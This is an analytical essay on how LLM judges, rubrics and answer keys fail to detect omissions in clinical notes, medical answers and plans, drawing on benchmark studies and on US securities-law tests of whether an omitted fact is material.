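The pipeline is also weak at detecting commission errors. An invented fact doesn't remove any of the listed facts from the note, so it has little effect on the score. The pipeline's paired discrimination on commission errors was 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single-call method. Anyone using the pipeline would need another judge to look for false statements.

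### Why an average hides the missing fact

The pipeline's decision rule matters as much as its list. A more common approach, averaging the verdicts and flagging notes with a low average, can score a note with a missing fact above a complete one. Suppose two notes should each contain 38 facts. The first leaves out only the allergy, so it scores 37 out of 38, or 97.4%. The second is complete, but the checker wrongly marks two minor facts absent, so it scores 36 out of 38, or 94.7%.

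Fox and colleagues gave critical facts more weight in their average, but the problem remained. Complete notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929, a difference easily hidden by the variation among notes. On the 47 held-out consultations, the average caught 7.6% of notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The rule about critical facts used the same verdicts and caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

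The researchers devised the rule after seeing those verdicts, which could have made it look better than it was. But it caught 27.8% of the 162 omissions from other consultations, so the result doesn't seem to come from fitting the rule to one set of notes.

Flagging notes for missing supporting facts as well would raise detection to 59.0%, but it would also flag 35.7% of complete notes. Good notes often leave out supporting facts, so the rule depends on the severity grades, which are also uncertain. The physician author graded ten facts that had triggered the rule and rated only one critical. After seeing the model's reasons, the physician rated six critical and all ten at least supporting.

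### What made the difference

The pipeline gives the judge a list of facts and asks for a verdict on each one instead of a score for the whole note. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fox and colleagues gave a whole-note judge the pipeline's list but still asked for a single score. They also gave some whole-note judges a reasoning budget. The table shows paired discrimination on the same 131 omission pairs for every row. The last row is a simpler pipeline that skips the severity grades.

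| Method | Without reasoning | With a high reasoning budget |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-note judge | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Whole-note judge with the fact list | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| GEPA's prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| A separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | not tested |

Without reasoning, the list raised the score by 0.064, about 30% of the total difference of 0.216. The separate verdicts account for the rest. This split is approximate because the judge with the list ran only once and the lists weren't quite identical. The list alone may have helped so little because the judge used only four different scores across 198 notes, so most of any information it had about individual facts was lost.

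The quality of the list matters too. Another judge in the study used a list of about 62 facts per consultation, without checking whether a note needed them, and flagged any note that didn't cover them all, including 98.7% of complete notes. Yet its underlying scores separated notes with omissions from their twins as well as the pipeline did, so the list contained useful information that the decision rule didn't use.

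Giving the plain whole-note judge a reasoning budget closed nearly half the gap between it and the simpler pipeline. The asymmetry between omissions and commission errors remained, because reasoning also made judges better at finding commission errors.

The reasoning results also weaken one of the paper's arguments for listing the facts. Fox and colleagues say that the pipeline and GEPA's prompt independently ended up using this method. But with the same reasoning budget, a plain prompt that never mentions listing facts scored 0.670, against 0.669 for GEPA's. GEPA's prompt did give almost all complete notes a score of exactly 10, which made it easy to set a cut-off, but the researchers didn't test whether the plain prompt would do the same. The evidence for listing facts therefore comes mostly from the pipeline.

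### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Neither method can detect that a fact is missing from its main place in a note when the fact is restated elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single-call method flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate on complete notes.

Whether a judge should flag these notes is debatable, because the information is still there. Fox and colleagues reply that it is usually in the wrong place. In 55 of the 61 such notes in the full collection, the surviving statement was under a different heading. A doctor who looks under "Allergies" before prescribing may not read the reasoning at the end. But in 37 of the 61, the fact survived in the assessment and plan, which the next clinician is likely to read.

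The judges' instructions also explain some of the failure. The simpler pipeline's judge is told to count a fact as present even if it's recorded in an unexpected section, and GEPA's judge is told not to penalise a note for recording a fact only once. A judge that follows these instructions should pass most of the restated cases. The methods don't detect misplaced facts as tested, but they might with different instructions. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would require first deciding which facts belong in each one.

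### Are the gains real?

The pipeline and the benchmark both use a model to list the transcript's facts, and both count a listed fact as omitted if it isn't in the note. The same model wrote the lists for both. The pipeline might therefore do well because both rely on the same assumptions about what a note should contain.

Fox and colleagues offer several replies. The judge with 62 facts used different prompts and a different model to make its list, and it separated the pairs about as well as the pipeline did. The method for making fact sheets recovered nearly all the facts that human authors had listed. The pipeline and the best whole-note judge gave different results on ten notes, and the physician author agreed with the pipeline on all ten. They also cite DeLucia and colleagues (2026), who found a similar weakness in judges of medical chatbot answers.

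These replies make it unlikely that the result depends on one prompt or one model. They don't answer the broader objection, because the judge with 62 facts also works by listing what is in the transcript. The physician mostly had to say whether a fact was in the note, not whether the note needed it. Independent clinicians would have to mark the omissions in a set of notes to settle that, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet done this for their benchmark.

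As the nearest thing to an outside test, the researchers ran the judges on real scribe output from the companion census. They used 87 notes with an omission confirmed in the census and 174 with no errors found there.

| Judge | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the original eight | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single-call method | 85.1% | 44.2% |

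Both new methods caught more omissions than they had on the benchmark, but their false-alarm rates were seven to eight times higher. After the researchers moved the single-call method's cut-off from 10 to 8, it caught 32.2% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. That is better than the best original judge, but the researchers chose the new cut-off using the same notes they tested it on. A clinic would have to set its own cut-off, and the right value may differ between scribes.

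Some of the alarms counted as false are probably correct, because the census used a strict standard. When Fox and colleagues had the same model review about a fifth of the notes again with a more lenient instruction, it confirmed 79.0% of the suspected errors instead of 9.3%. Two clinicians looked at a few of the suspected errors that the census had rejected and thought all of them were genuine. So a note may be missing something even if the census found nothing.

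The pipeline flagged 45 of the real notes that had a confirmed omission, and in 34 of them it appears to have named the same missing fact, judging by shared words. This specificity is encouraging, but the census relied on the same three models as the pipeline, so both may reflect the same assumptions about what belongs in a note.

Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the pipeline themselves. They have published the benchmark, the prompts and the judges' answers, so others can check the main results. The products' terms of service prevented them from publishing the real scribes' notes, which makes the test on real notes harder to repeat. Most of the figures come from one model family with reasoning off. Given how much reasoning and a change of model helped, newer models may well do better.

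### Do people have the same trouble?

Fox and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry is typical of machine judges, because human reviewers seem to miss omissions and other errors about equally often. They base this on Biro and colleagues' *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in a simulation received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians corrected the errors before sending the replies.

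According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal properly with the errors, so only a quarter to about a third succeeded. The rates were similar for omissions and wrong statements. These success rates are close to the detection rates of the pipeline and the single-call method on OmissionBench, but the tasks are too different to compare directly, because the physicians were answering messages and had no transcript to check against.

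Four flawed replies are too few to show that people find omissions as easily as other errors. One unusually obvious omission or one subtle wrong statement could have hidden a difference. The study does show that physicians often miss both kinds of error when editing an AI draft. People may do better when they have the source text. In a study by Bedi and colleagues (2026), cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians who had it found 50.4% of omissions. Nobody has yet given OmissionBench to human reviewers.

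## Rubrics and answer keys that cannot register an omission

The judges in OmissionBench could take their list of facts from a transcript. A plan usually has no transcript to check against, so anyone who tests AI reviewers on plans has to write a rubric or answer key in advance that states what a good review would say. If every item comes from the plan itself, a reviewer gets no credit for noticing what the plan lacks. A model that grades the reviews could add missing items from its own knowledge, but models have been better at judging items they are given than at listing the items themselves.

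### The argument

Suppose a rubric has n criteria, and a review earns wᵢ points for meeting criterion i. The score of a review R is

s(R) = w₁c₁(R) + … + wₙcₙ(R)

where cᵢ(R) is 1 if the review meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose also that every criterion concerns something the document contains, such as a wrong date. Now take an essential that the document lacks. No criterion mentions it. If we add the correct comment "this is missing" to R, none of the cᵢ change, so the score stays the same. Every such pair of reviews is a tie, which means that the rubric's paired discrimination is 0.5, or chance.

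For example, an online shop has this plan for releasing a new checkout page:

1. At 8:00 p.m., start the automated tests, which take 40 minutes.
2. At 8:20 p.m., install the new version on all four servers.
3. Make one test purchase with a credit card.
4. At 9:00 p.m., announce the new checkout to customers.
5. The next morning, tell the support staff what has changed.

Like the earlier database plan, this one has no rollback step. Someone reads the plan and writes a rubric with five criteria, each worth one point:

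1. The review points out that installation starts before the tests finish.
2. The review questions changing all four servers at once.
3. The review objects that one credit card purchase is too small a test.
4. The review points out that customers will hear about the change before the support staff do.
5. Every comment quotes the passage it criticises.

| Review | Criteria 1–4 | Criterion 5 | Total |
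|---|---|---|---|
| A: makes the four expected comments, with quotations | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B: makes the same comments and adds that there is no rollback step | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C: reports only the missing rollback step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B would tie if not for the fifth criterion, which costs B a point because its most important comment has no passage to quote. The quotation rule does make invented faults easy to catch. If the grader is lenient, Reviewer B could satisfy the rule by quoting step 2 and attaching the comment there, but a strict grader would give the better review the lower score.

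An answer key that lists only the four visible faults has the same problem. The scorer would count B's comment about rollback as a false alarm, which would lower B's precision.

### What a grader can add

The argument assumes that each criterion is about something in the document and that the grader applies the criteria as written, but either assumption can be false. An experienced engineer writing the rubric may notice the missing rollback step and add a criterion for it. That criterion comes from her knowledge of releases, even though she thought of it while reading the plan.

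The rubric could also include a broad criterion, such as "The review identifies any important omissions", but how well this works depends on the review. Review B names the rollback step, so the grader only has to judge whether the plan lacks one and whether it needs one. Review A names no omissions, so the grader has to think of rollback itself to mark the review down. A grader that can assess a named omission but can't find omissions itself would give Review B the point, but might also accept a review that wrongly reports no omissions. If a review listed 20 plausible gaps, the grader's difficulty would instead be deciding which of them matter.

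A rubric cannot register an omission if all its criteria come from the text. With other rubrics, detecting an omission depends on how well the grader can list the essentials and separate them from what would only be nice to have.

### Judging is easier than listing

Chen and colleagues compared the two abilities in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. Each of the 240 items in their main test has 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In the listing task, the model writes out every word that fits the rule. In the judging task, it answers yes or no about one word at a time. A program generates the answer key, so the key is certain to be complete. The table shows F1 scores. The Qwen2.5 models range from 3 billion (3B) to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

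| Model | Listing | Judging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | 0.286 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.673 | 0.932 | 0.259 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.881 | 0.961 | 0.080 |

Listing improved with size, but the 72B model still listed words less accurately than the 3B model judged them. Two Llama models had smaller gaps between judging and listing, of 0.128 and 0.190. With numbers instead of words, and rules such as "is even", the Qwen models judged almost perfectly but still had gaps of 0.21 to 0.30.

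Omissions are only part of the reason for the low listing scores. In one follow-up, the 7B model listed between 5.5 and 6.8 words on average, depending on the prompt, when the right answer averaged 4.9. It was including wrong words as well as leaving out right ones. In another follow-up, 42% of the words the 3B model listed weren't among the 15 at all.

The main test is also easier than finding an omission in a plan, because the models are given every candidate. Another test, in which models had to list every English word with a given meaning, is a closer match. Its answer key came from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The 3B model found 23% of WordNet's words and the 72B model found 58%, while their F1 scores for judging individual words were 0.331 and 0.786. WordNet lacks some synonyms, so a few of the models' "wrong" answers were probably right, but this doesn't inflate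 the share of WordNet's words that they found.

Asking the models several times didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues had each model write ten varied lists, combined them, and asked the same model to judge each entry. The combined lists contained at most 55% of the right answers, and the filtered versions were no better overall than a single attempt.

### Finding what an answer key leaves out

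Chen and colleagues also used the synonym lists to test models as reviewers of answer keys. They gave a model a complete key, a key with two wrong words added, or a key with two right words removed, and asked it to make corrections.

| Model | Added words found | Removed words found | Words proposed per complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
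| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models found added words about six to seven times as often as removed ones. The paper's abstract gives this ratio as a general result, but for the 72B model it was only 2.3. That model found more of the missing words, but it also proposed far more words overall. On average, it proposed adding more than five words to a complete key, which has only three to eight.

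GPT-5.1 found 85.8% of the added synonyms and 56.9% of the removed ones, a much smaller difference. It also proposed additions to 84.2% of the complete keys. Chen and colleagues subtract this false-alarm rate from the 56.9% detection rate, get −0.273, and conclude that GPT-5.1 adds spurious words more often than it recovers real ones. The subtraction seems too harsh, because the detection rate counts only the missing word while the false-alarm rate counts any addition, and a random addition would almost never be the missing word. Still, a person reading GPT-5.1's suggestions would find additions to most keys whether or not anything was missing.

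Part of the difficulty would affect any reviewer, even one who can always tell whether an item belongs in the key once someone names it. Suppose the key lists A and B. Checking both will expose any wrong entry, but the full answer could be {A, B}, {A, B, C} or {A, B, D}, and every check gives the same result in all three cases until the reviewer thinks of C or D. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that checking items one at a time can't certify that a key is complete, unless the reviewer can check every possible item or has other information, such as how many items there should be. Reviewers can still notice omissions. For example, an engineer who thinks of rollback can check for it immediately.

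A review that only removes entries can therefore make a key more accurate but never more complete. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system that used ten models to produce 43,227 school test questions. Some questions needed a key listing every acceptable answer. As the system reviewed its own keys over several rounds, wrong entries became less common and omissions more common. Among the 2,586 open-format failures, a commercial evaluator faulted the key 316 times for omitting a valid answer and 33 times for including a wrong one.

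That ratio rests on 349 diagnoses, far fewer than the 43,227 questions usually cited with it in the paper. The evaluator was also unreliable. When it regraded the same open-format questions, it repeated only 25% of its failing verdicts. Chen and colleagues treat the ratio as evidence of a direction, not as a measured rate, which seems right.

An incomplete key can also affect what a model learns. In one experiment, a 3B model practised giving a word with a stated meaning and received a reward if the word was in the key. A key written by a larger model contained 51% of WordNet's words. After training with that key, 72.6% of the model's answers matched WordNet, compared with 91.1% after training with WordNet's own lists. The comparison favours WordNet because it was also the test, and the model-written key contained wrong words too. With number rules, the model-written key had 93% of the right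 answers, and the loss was only 1.9 points. A reviewer trained on a rubric that does not list the essentials missing from a document is worse off than either of these models, because it would never receive a reward for finding one.

### When a short rule exists

Models do much better when they can state a rule instead of listing everything it covers. Chen and colleagues asked the three smaller Qwen models to write a short program that tests whether a word fits the rule. On the 15 words, these programs had F1 scores between 0.978 and 0.999, whereas the 3B model's own lists scored 0.259.

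Reasoning closed most of the remaining gap in the stronger models. On a sample of 120 word lists, GPT-5.1 with reasoning scored 0.976 for listing and 0.984 for judging, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.964 and 0.999. This is probably because reasoning lets a model go through the words one by one before it writes its list.

The prompt supplied the rule in these experiments, but Chen and colleagues also had models work out the requirements from a description. The model read what a computer function should do and wrote tests that any correct version should pass. On one standard set of problems, the Qwen models' tests accepted only 19% to 42% of programs known to be correct. Most of the faulty tests the researchers examined ran properly but expected the wrong output, so the models were inventing requirements rather than forgetting them. Reasoning reduced the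 gap between judging programs and writing tests from 0.274 to 0.096 for Claude Opus 4.8, but didn't help GPT-5.1.

Some essentials in a plan follow from a short rule. For example, "Every change to a live system needs a way to undo it" would lead a reviewer from step 2 of the checkout plan to the missing rollback step. But somebody has to supply that rule, and it would not reveal that the plan also needs someone with the authority to cancel the release. Reasoning may therefore not produce a complete list of a plan's essentials, even though it produces a complete list of words with double letters.

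### Comparing model-written rubrics with human ones

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares rubrics by how much they help a judge choose the better of two answers. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers to instructions in areas such as coding, science and general chat. For each instruction, human annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria without seeing either answer.

The paper's rubric writers worked from the instruction alone, so their criteria could cover things that an answer left out. One of its examples is a request for a walking tour for elderly people, which implies rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither. A tour with no rest breaks fails the criterion for them, even if everything it says about the sights is correct. This method gives less protection against omissions when the instruction is "Review this plan", because the rubric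 writer then reads the plan too.

Judges that wrote their own rubrics chose the better answer about 58% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found a 27% accuracy gap between model-written and human rubrics, which giving models more computing time didn't close. They conclude that models check explicit requirements well but struggle to identify the implicit ones experts consider important. The gap may be smaller on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted.

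They also measured how much of the human rubric each model-written rubric covered:

rubric recall = human criteria that the model's rubric matches / all human criteria

Suppose the human rubric for the walking tour asks for rest breaks, accessible routes, nearby toilets and a short total distance. A model's rubric asks for rest breaks, accessible routes and a plan for hot weather. It matches two of the four human criteria, so its recall is 50%. The hot-weather criterion counts as a "hallucination" because it matches nothing on the human list, although many tour guides would consider it sensible.

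The human rubric can also have gaps. Two annotators work independently on each instruction, and a senior reviewer combines their rubrics, keeping only the consensus criteria. This removes eccentric requirements, but it could also remove an essential one that only one annotator thought of. A model could therefore reach 100% recall against the human rubric and still miss an essential requirement.

### Planted omissions in medical answers

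*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics written by physicians register omissions, along with other errors, by planting 13 types of error in answers to medical questions. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the original answers, and another model, which didn't see the rubrics, introduced a single error into each. For an omission, it removed a critical step, instruction or safeguard.

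A grader then scored the original and the flawed answer separately, using the rubric from one of three benchmarks. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a collection of health conversations, and for HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own tasks. A model wrote the rubrics for LiveMedBench from reference answers. The table gives the results for omissions.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Tie | Flawed answer scored higher | Paired discrimination |
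|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 0.615 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.9% | 76.4% | 6.7% | 0.551 |
| HealthBench Professional | 9.6% | 87.9% | 2.6% | 0.535 |

All three results are above chance, so these rubrics can register omissions, but in most cases the score didn't change. HealthBench Professional did worst, perhaps because its rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench. The original answers may also have been incomplete, since nobody checked.

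Omissions ranked fifth in detectability among the 13 error types on HealthBench, and were one of only three types detected above chance on all three benchmarks. Wrong doses and invented evidence were harder to detect, although both are visible on the page.

Farrow and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the rubrics cover. They used three models to identify which of HealthBench's question-specific criteria concerned the content each planted error changed. The next table shows how often no criterion did.

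| Error type | No relevant criterion | Paired discrimination of the whole rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Advising too little urgency | 24% | 0.846 |
| Omission | 35% | 0.615 |
| Wrong treatment | 45% | 0.774 |
| Wrong dose | 72% | 0.541 |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 88% | 0.518 |
| Invented evidence | 95% | 0.516 |

A rubric is partly a list of what an answer should contain, so its writer can anticipate many omissions. For example, a physician can anticipate that a good answer about chest pain will tell the patient to seek urgent care. Anticipating which study a model will invent is much harder.

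Coverage doesn't explain everything, since omissions had better coverage than wrong treatments but were harder to detect. One reason may be that a grader can recognise some wrong statements with little help. HealthBench's generic criteria, which apply to many questions, individually had a paired discrimination of 0.651 when an answer urged unnecessary emergency care, but only 0.504 for omissions. Relevant specific criteria reached 0.589 for omissions. Generic criteria were also close to chance on wrong doses and thresholds, so their weakness isn't limited to omissions.

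Switching graders didn't help with omissions either. In a separate set of HealthBench pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-4.1 on most error types, including wrong diagnoses (0.722 against 0.591), but slightly lower on omissions (0.600 against 0.627). We would expect this if a grader only checks for a missing item when the rubric names it.

Even a relevant criterion detected omissions only weakly. Farrow and colleagues don't explain why, but a criterion on the right subject can still be too loose. For example, an answer that says to consult a doctor might meet the criterion "Gives advice about stopping the medicine" even after its warning against stopping suddenly has been removed.

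Longer rubrics are not enough. On HealthBench, questions with more criteria had fewer ties but no better paired discrimination. The additional criteria broke some ties in favour of the flawed answer.

Farrow and colleagues also tried adding a criterion for each error type, including a broad one for omissions. In early runs, the grader misread the omission criterion and marked answers as having an omission even when, according to its own explanation, nothing was missing, so the researchers had to reword the criterion. Checking an answer's claims against web searches caught many errors that the rubrics had missed. This method can't look up a claim that the answer never makes, and the researchers left omissions out of that test.

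Specific criteria work well for the facts they name. Farrow and colleagues showed this with 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers from another benchmark, MedHallu. One set of rubrics consisted mostly of criteria about particular facts. On the hardest pairs, removing those criteria reduced paired discrimination from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. Specific criteria also made the choice of grader matter less, because a weaker model needed less medical knowledge. The model that wrote these rubrics had background information about the correct answers, so the result shows that a well-informed list is useful more than it shows that a model can write one.

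### When judges and clinicians report different gaps

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, asked AI judges directly whether medical answers were complete. The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini. Each used either a three-point scale for missing content, a five-point scale for potential harm, or a checklist specific to the question. For the two scales, the researchers also tried prompts with worked examples.

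The answers came from MedExpert and HealthBench. MedExpert has 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, with clinicians' notes on what each answer omits. The researchers took 1,281 conversations from HealthBench and used GPT-4.1 to grade a prepared answer to each against the physicians' criteria. They counted an answer as complete if it met at least 75% of the criteria, so an answer could lack a critical item and still pass.

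DeLucia and colleagues report the AUC, which is like paired discrimination but compares a randomly chosen complete answer with a randomly chosen incomplete one, usually to a different question. Excluding one set of results, the AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, and the best result on MedExpert was 0.56. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they chose answers at random.

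With checklists, the AUC on HealthBench was between 0.85 and 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues exclude these scores as circular. The judges had the same physicians' criteria that GPT-4.1 had used to decide which answers were complete. On MedExpert, the models had to write their own checklists, using criteria from two similar HealthBench questions as examples, and the AUC fell to 0.50 or 0.51.

The high scores show that different models largely agree on whether an answer contains the items on a given list. They don't establish that the list includes everything a patient needs, because anything essential missing from the physicians' criteria would be missing from both the checklist and the key. The drop on MedExpert is consistent with the idea that writing the list is the hard part, although every method did poorly there.

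The judge could also reach the correct verdict but miss the omission the clinician had found. The clinician rated one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy incomplete because it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge also rated it incomplete, but because it didn't say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Someone who revised the answer using the judge's comments would not address the clinician's concern.

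Across all cases in which judge and clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on the omission in only 24.6%, partly agreed in 45.2%, and gave entirely different reasons in 30.2%. GPT-5 Mini made these comparisons and was also one of the judges, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Its instructions also made full agreement easier to reach, because a judge that named the clinician's omission got full credit no matter how many others it listed.

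Judges that wrongly called an answer incomplete had most often reported a gap the clinician considered non-essential. Such gaps accounted for 50% to 81% of the false alarms, depending on the method, and the share was highest for checklists. In another kind of false alarm, the judge required the depth of information a doctor would need. Adding worked examples to the three-point scale raised the share of these from 15.4% to 34.4%.

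In most misses, the judge showed no awareness of the clinician's concern. With the three-point scale, these fell from 77.0% of misses without worked examples to 49.9% with them, but the share in which the judge noticed the omission and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27.3 percentage points. The examples seem to have helped judges notice omissions more than they helped them decide which ones mattered.

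A rubric rewards over-flagging if it gives points for each omission a review finds but takes none away for trivial ones. A reviewer could then raise its score by listing everything the document might conceivably include. Penalising the extra items requires deciding which gaps are essential, and even clinicians' notes don't settle that without a threshold. In MedExpert, an answer with only mild omissions counts as complete, so a judge that calls it incomplete is wrong by that standard, even if the clinician noticed the same gap.

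## When an omission is material: the test in securities law

Since 1976, courts applying US securities law have decided whether an omitted fact is material by asking how much it would have mattered to a reasonable investor who had all the other available information. Investors can sue a company that leaves a material fact out of certain disclosures, but leaving one out isn't always unlawful. One important rule applies only if the omission makes something else the company said misleading.

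### The total mix

The threshold comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969, National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family, and five of National's nominees joined TSC's ten-member board. The board later approved a plan to sell all of TSC's assets to National in exchange for National securities. The two companies recommended the deal in a joint proxy statement, a document that asks shareholders for their votes, and the deal went through.

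Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over what the proxy statement left out. It didn't mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, or that National's executive vice president chaired TSC's executive committee. It also left out that both companies had told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that National might count as TSC's parent company.

An appeals court ruled for Northway on these points, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court changed "might" to "would", so an omission is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the missing fact important when voting. Northway didn't have to show that the fact would have changed anyone's vote, but it did have to show a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought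 the fact significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.

The Court thought the lower threshold would do more harm than good. If managers feared liability for every insignificant omission, they might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". Giving a reviewer a point for every omission it reports creates the same incentive. The Court didn't want a very high threshold either. Management controls what goes into a proxy statement, so the Court thought doubts about how critical a fact was should favour the shareholders.

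The result depended heavily on the rest of the proxy statement, which prominently disclosed National's 34% stake and its five nominees on the board, and listed the jobs those nominees held at National. A shareholder who knew this might have learned little more from being told about the two chairmanships. The Court added that if the statement had left out the stake and the nominees, those omissions would have been material beyond dispute.

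Whether a missing fact is essential depends partly on what else the document contains. This gives some support to the judges in OmissionBench that passed a clinical note when the missing fact still appeared under another heading. But the Court had in mind a shareholder who reads more than the "bottom line", and a busy doctor may not read the whole note.

The Court found another alleged omission harder to assess. The proxy statement reported an investment bank's opinion that the deal was fair, based partly on the "substantial premium" shareholders would receive over the market price of their shares. Part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The statement gave their market price, $5.25, but left out that the bank had valued them at about $3.50. The size of the premium on TSC's common stock depends on which prices we use:

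| Value of each warrant | Date of the other prices | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| $5.25 | November, just before the proxy statement | 22% |
| $3.50 | November, just before the proxy statement | 2% |
| $3.50 | October, when the companies set the terms | 14% |

The appeals court relied on the 2% figure. The companies preferred 14%, arguing that TSC's share price had risen by November because investors already knew about the deal. The Supreme Court left a trial to decide whether the statement had misled shareholders about the premium and whether the difference was material. A judge can settle materiality without a trial only when an omission is so obviously important that "reasonable minds cannot differ". None of Northway's examples met that standard, but the Court did not rule that the omitted facts were immaterial.

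### Weighing probability against magnitude

Some omitted facts concern events that may never happen. In the US Supreme Court case *Basic v Levinson* (1988), the event was a merger. The company Basic began discussing one with Combustion Engineering in September 1976. During 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued, alleging that the denials had kept the price down.

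Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on the deal's price and structure. This rule would be easy to apply, but investors may care about a possible merger long before then. The Court adopted the TSC test and, for uncertain events, weighed the probability of the event against its magnitude. A takeover can therefore become material while it is still unlikely, because few events matter more to a small company.

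Suppose a company's shares trade at $20, and investors don't know about two possible events. The company has a 10% chance of being taken over at $40 a share and a 90% chance of winning a contract that would add 10 cents to the value of each share.

| Event | Probability | Gain per share | Probability × gain | Share of the current price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 10% | $20.00 | $2.00 | 10% |
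| Contract | 90% | $0.10 | $0.09 | 0.45% |

The takeover is much less likely than the contract, but an investor deciding whether to sell would care about it far more. The Court named evidence of probability, such as board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers, and evidence of magnitude, such as the size of the two companies. It didn't tell judges to multiply probability by magnitude, and it gave no figure above which an event becomes material.

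The same reasoning applies to a plan with no rollback step. The new system may well work, but the reader would want to know that the plan includes no way to restore the old one if it doesn't.

The Court also rejected the appeals court's view that Basic's denials made the talks material, however preliminary they were, because a false or incomplete statement about an insignificant fact does not make the fact significant. It did not accept that a good reason for secrecy makes information less material. Such a reason may affect whether a company has a duty to disclose the talks, which is a separate question.

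### Why there is no statistical cut-off

Matrixx asked the US Supreme Court to adopt a numerical threshold for materiality in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). The company sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its sales, according to the investors who sued. They alleged that Matrixx knew of patients who had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and that a researcher had sent it summaries of earlier studies on the toxicity of zinc, one of the remedy's ingredients. Matrixx nevertheless told the market that Zicam was "poised for growth" and forecast that revenue would rise by more than 50%, a figure it later raised to 80%.

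Matrixx argued that the reports couldn't be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so many. The Court rejected that requirement. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, it reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence that isn't statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might sometimes do the same.

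The Court didn't require drug companies to disclose every report of a side effect, as they had feared. People who take a medicine sometimes fall ill for other reasons, so a report alone doesn't show that the medicine was the cause. According to the New York Times, the Court told companies and courts to consider the source, content and context of the reports. In this case, three medical professionals and researchers had allegedly told Matrixx about more than ten patients, and Zicam was central to its business. That was enough for the lawsuit to continue. The Court assumed that the investors' allegations were true, so it didn't decide whether Zicam had harmed anyone.

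### Half-truths and pure omissions

Even a material omission may not break the law. The US Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored liquids, including a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for high-sulphur fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%.

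Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), an SEC rule against fraud in buying and selling securities. The rule prohibits false statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to make the "statements made" not misleading. Moab argued that Macquarie should have disclosed the fuel rule because of Item 303, a separate regulation that requires companies to describe known trends likely to materially affect their income.

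The Court unanimously held that violating Item 303 isn't enough by itself to violate Rule 10b-5(b). The rule covers half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because they leave out an important qualification. It doesn't cover pure omissions, where the company says nothing on the subject and the circumstances give its silence no particular meaning. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell them he ate the cake.

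According to its investors, Matrixx warned in a November 2003 filing that product liability claims could harm its business, but didn't mention that two people had already sued. This kind of warning is a half-truth because it is accurate, but a reader could take it to mean that nobody had sued yet.

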